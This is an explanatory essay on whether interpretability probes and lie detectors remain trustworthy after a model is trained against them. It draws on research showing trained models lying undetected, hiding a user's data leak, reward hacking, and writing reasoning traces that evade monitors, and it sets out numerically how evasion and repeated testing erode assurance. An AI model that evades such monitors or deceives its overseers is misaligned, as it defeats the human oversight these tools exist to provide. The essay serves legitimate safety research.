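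Goodfire's experiment also gave the model less reason to cheat than Cundy and Gleave's did. A bad correction that got past the probe could receive about as much reward as a good one, but no labeller preferred the bad one. In the lie-detector studies, an unflagged lie received twice as much reward as the truth. Goodfire's result is therefore weaker evidence about what would happen when raters prefer false answers.

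## Can a tool used in training still show that a model is safe?

It can, but only if the tool still gives different readings for honest and deceptive models after the training. A developer can't assume this, and in some experiments the tool clearly didn't.

Shah and colleagues use "assurance" to cover both deciding whether to deploy a model and using interpretability as the source of truth about how well an alignment technique works. Interpretability is attractive for both because deceptive and honest behaviour should come from different computations, even if the outputs look the same. Training against the tool can remove this advantage, since the model may then be rewarded for passing the internal test as well as for its outputs.

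### What a clear reading is worth

Suppose that one in ten of the models a developer might produce is deceptive, and that an interpretability tool raises no alarm for 99% of honest models and 5% of deceptive ones. Out of 1,000 models, 891 honest and 5 deceptive ones would raise no alarm. The chance that a model is deceptive if it raises no alarm is 5 in 896, or about 0.6%, down from 10% before the test.

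Now suppose the developer trains against the tool, and deceptive models learn to get a clear reading 95% of the time. The table shows this case and a second one, in which the training also makes half of the deceptive models honest. The numbers are invented.

| Case | Deceptive models per 1,000 | Deceptive, clear reading | Honest, clear reading | Risk after a clear reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training against the tool | 100 | 5 | 891 | 0.6% |
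| Deceptive models learn to evade | 100 | 95 | 891 | 9.6% |
| Half become honest, the rest evade | 50 | 47.5 | 940.5 | 4.8% |

The general rule is Bayes' theorem, written in odds:

odds of deception after a clear reading = odds before × (share of deceptive models with a clear reading / share of honest models with a clear reading)

The fraction in brackets starts at 5/99, so a clear reading cuts the odds about twentyfold. After evasion, the fraction is 95/99, so a clear reading barely changes the odds.

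In the last row, training has halved the number of deceptive models, but the test adds almost no information, since the risk is 5% before it and 4.8% after. A developer who still believed the tool's original error rates would calculate a risk of 0.3%, about eighteen times too low. This false confidence is the main danger in using a tool for assurance after training against it.

The lie-detector experiments had a similar result. Cundy and Gleave trained one model with a 57% detector, and almost all of its answers scored below the alarm threshold used in training, although 93% of them were lies. The model they trained with a 95% detector also produced few alarms, but it lied in only 8% of its answers. A developer who knew only that alarms were rare couldn't tell the two models apart.

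Both lie-detector studies used the probe only at the labelling stage, but this doesn't preserve it as evidence that the model is safe, because the probe's errors still affect the model's training through the reward model. In the experiments by Hollinsworth and colleagues, models lied undetected more often when the reward model more strongly preferred undetected lies to honest answers. The correlation ranged from 0.52 to 0.87 across the Llama models and from 0.73 to 0.94 across the Qwen models.

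### Lowering the alarm threshold

A probe that no longer raises alarms may still contain useful information. On 100 prompts, Cundy and Gleave found that many answers from the model that lied 93% of the time scored well above the dataset's truthful answers but below the alarm threshold. A lower threshold would catch many of these lies but raise more false alarms.

This signal survived because Cundy and Gleave made weak detectors by raising the threshold on a good probe. The labels depended only on whether an answer scored above or below that threshold, so the model had little to gain from lowering a score that was already below it. A probe that was weak because it was trained on poor examples might not have this signal.

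A developer could also look for a shift in the overall scores instead of classifying each answer. The scores of the model that lied 93% of the time did not resemble those of either the honest or the deceptive answers in the dataset, which should prompt an investigation. But the model trained with DPO, which uses a fixed set of answer pairs, also had clearly raised scores, and it lied in only 15% of its answers. A shift can therefore show that something has changed, but not how often the model lies. Lowering the threshold would also produce many false alarms for the DPO model, because most of its answers were truthful.

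The probe scores some lies so low that any threshold that caught them would also flag truthful answers. In an example from Hollinsworth and colleagues, an activist asks an AI assistant how preparations for a protest are going. The assistant has a report that the activist's personal data has leaked to the company she is protesting against. One trained model hid the leak and talked about police patrols and counter-protesters, and the probe gave its answer a score of 0.0009. Another trained model disclosed the leak, and its answer scored 0.0043.

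Evasion may also leave signs in the text. When Cundy and Gleave almost removed the penalty for drifting from the reference model, every answer followed a template beginning "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest". Anyone reading a few answers would notice this without a probe. But at the default penalty, the answers were much more varied and fluent.

### Refitting the probe after training

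Training changes a model's activations, so an old probe may fail simply because it no longer matches the model. Refitting means training a new probe on the activations of the trained model, which takes little work for a linear probe if the labels already exist.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tried this with Llama models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and refitting did not solve the problem. The share of answers that were undetected lies stayed the same, within the variation between training runs, at every detector setting they compared. This supports their main results, because it suggests that the missed lies weren't caused by scoring answers with the original model.

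This result makes sense, because the models could evade the probe only by changing what they wrote. Refitting can correct for changed activations, but it can't train a probe on a kind of lie missing from its labelled examples. A probe trained on the new lies might do better, but someone would first have to find and label them, which is hardest for the outputs that need amplified oversight.

Wehner and Fritz's toxicity study is more encouraging. They trained a small model to prefer less toxic replies, then tested the probes used to choose the replies, probes held out of training, and new probes fitted to the trained model. The table gives the AUC for each.

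| What chose the preferred replies | Probes used in training | Held-out probes | Refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | None | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Wehner and Fritz conclude that refitting recovers high accuracy and makes large sets of probes mostly unnecessary, but the table only partly supports this. When training used one probe, refitted probes did slightly worse than that probe, so there was little lost accuracy to recover.

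Their other experiment, which added the probe's score directly to the training penalty, fits their conclusion better. The training probes' AUC fell to 0.942–0.958, compared with 0.974 after ordinary training, while refitted probes reached 0.957–0.973. But this training barely reduced toxicity, so it may have been too weak to cause serious evasion. Wehner and Fritz also warn that the results are noisy.

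### Keeping a tool in reserve

Cundy and Gleave recommend additional held-out monitoring to check whether a model has adapted to the detector used for labelling. A held-out tool avoids the most direct problem because its errors never affect the reward. Its readings can still become less reliable, for at least two reasons.

A tool kept out of training may miss the same things as the tool used in training. Suppose a developer trains two lie detectors on different halves of one dataset, then uses one to train the model and keeps the other in reserve. If the dataset contains no lies by omission, both detectors may miss them. In that case, a model that learns to evade the first detector by omitting facts will also evade the second. A reserved tool is more useful if it relies on different data or a different method. For detecting misuse, Shah and colleagues similarly recommend combining techniques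 whose failures are only partly correlated.

Ordinary training can also make a tool less accurate, even if the tool isn't used in that training. In the toxicity study, held-out probes did worst when a text classifier, rather than a probe, chose the replies. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing replies with a probe encourages the model to keep the features that probes detect. The classifier may instead have removed the obvious cases and left borderline ones, which are harder for any probe to classify. In either case, a developer would need to retest the reserved tool after training.

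A more basic problem is that a lie detector may miss lies the model tells without being instructed to. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested how often their detector scored a deceptive answer above a truthful answer to the same question. It was nearly perfect when they had instructed the model to lie, but at or near chance when the model had lied without instructions, for both the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models. Unprompted lies matter most for assurance, so finding no deception with this detector might be very weak evidence that a model is safe, even if no one had ever trained against the detector.

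That result needs some caution because the sample of unprompted lies was small and some of the labels look doubtful. In one example, a logistics AI has to report on the safety of donation shipments. In both the answer labelled deceptive and the one labelled truthful, it discloses in nearly the same words that explosive devices passed through a checkpoint undetected, so no detector could be expected to tell the two answers apart reliably. Still, near-perfect accuracy on instructed lies is weak evidence about accuracy on unprompted ones.

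### How repeated tests wear out

A tool can lose value even if no reward depends on it. *Putting up Bumpers*, a post on the alignment blog of the AI company Anthropic, proposes testing models with many largely independent methods, including interpretability audits. If a test finds signs of misalignment, developers look for the cause, return to an earlier point in training and try again. For example, tests on partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 found reward hacking on coding tasks, which Anthropic partly reduced by adjusting its training.

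Each time developers retrain a model and test it again, they put some selection pressure on the tests. If they keep changing the training until the tests no longer find a problem, they may end up choosing a model that evades the tests instead of an aligned one. Finding and fixing the cause of the problem, such as a faulty reward function, reduces this risk and is better than trying random changes until the model passes.

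Suppose a developer uses the tool from the invented example and keeps making new attempts until a model gets a clear reading. If one attempt in ten is deceptive and the attempts are independent, that model has a 0.6% chance of being deceptive, however many attempts came before it. But a long run of alarms suggests that deceptive models are more common than the developer thought. If nine attempts in ten are deceptive, the chance that the first model with a clear reading is deceptive rises to 31%. If every attempt is deceptive, there is a 51% chance that at least one of 14 attempts gets a clear reading.

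Using more tests helps a great deal if their errors are independent. Suppose each test misses 5% of deceptive models. With two tests, the chance that at least one of 100 deceptive models passes both is 22%. With six tests, the chance that at least one of 1,000 deceptive models passes all six is about 1 in 64,000. Real tests are likely to share some blind spots, so the true chances are probably higher.

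Anthropic thinks developers with excellent versions of all its proposed tests could plausibly repeat the process thousands of times without much damage. With only two or three tests, the process could fail after a handful of repetitions. In the post, Anthropic also suggests adding new tests late in the process, since earlier rounds can't have selected for models that pass them. It accepts that developers who use this strategy mostly give up on highly confident, principled arguments for safety.

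### Whether to train on interpretability tools at all

Some AI safety writers disapprove of training on interpretability tools. Wehner and Fritz cite the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz for the name "The Most Forbidden Technique". The argument for a ban is that a developer gives up a rare source of independent evidence in exchange for an improvement that may not be real. The same training can damage the tool, so the developer may also be unable to tell whether the improvement is real.

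Google DeepMind takes a softer position. In a caption to the diagram of its approach to misalignment, Shah and colleagues say it is useful to monitor a system during training, but "we may want to avoid using the monitor as a training signal", because the system might hide the bad behaviour instead of losing it. This is in tension with using interpretability in amplified oversight, where one purpose of the rater's judgement is to train the model. The two are compatible if raters use different tools from the ones that monitor the model.

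Developers face the same choice with written reasoning. Shah and colleagues cite research in which monitoring a model's reasoning trace caught much more reward hacking than monitoring its actions alone. But Cundy and Gleave note that when the researchers penalised traces that revealed a plan to cheat, the model learned to write traces that evaded the monitor.

The argument for training on some tools is that outputs alone may not contain enough information. Wehner and Fritz use the example of honesty, since a rater often can't tell from an answer whether the model believes it. Without a probe, training might reward convincing lies and make the model worse. Cundy and Gleave think it is generally unwise to put optimisation pressure on monitoring tools, but they expect developers to do something like it anyway to save money, and they would rather study the risks openly.

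A compromise is to train against some tools and reserve others. In the invented example, suppose training makes half of the deceptive models honest, and a reserved tool keeps its original error rates. A model that gets a clear reading from the reserved tool then has a 0.3% risk of being deceptive, compared with 0.6% without any training against tools. The result would still be slightly better if the reserved tool missed 10% of deceptive models, twice as many as before. But if the models' evasion works equally well on the reserved tool, the risk is 4.8%. Whether the compromise helps therefore depends on how well evasion of one tool carries over to another.

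Developers could measure how often the reserved tool misses deceptive models by building some and testing the tool on them. Shah and colleagues suggest using such models to study lie detectors, and Anthropic proposes that a red team with full knowledge of the tests should try to build a misaligned model that passes them all. To be 95% confident that a tool misses fewer than 10% of such models, a developer would need it to catch 29 out of 29. Even then, as Anthropic points out, a red team's failure is only indirect evidence of safety, because the team can build only a few of the many possible misaligned models.
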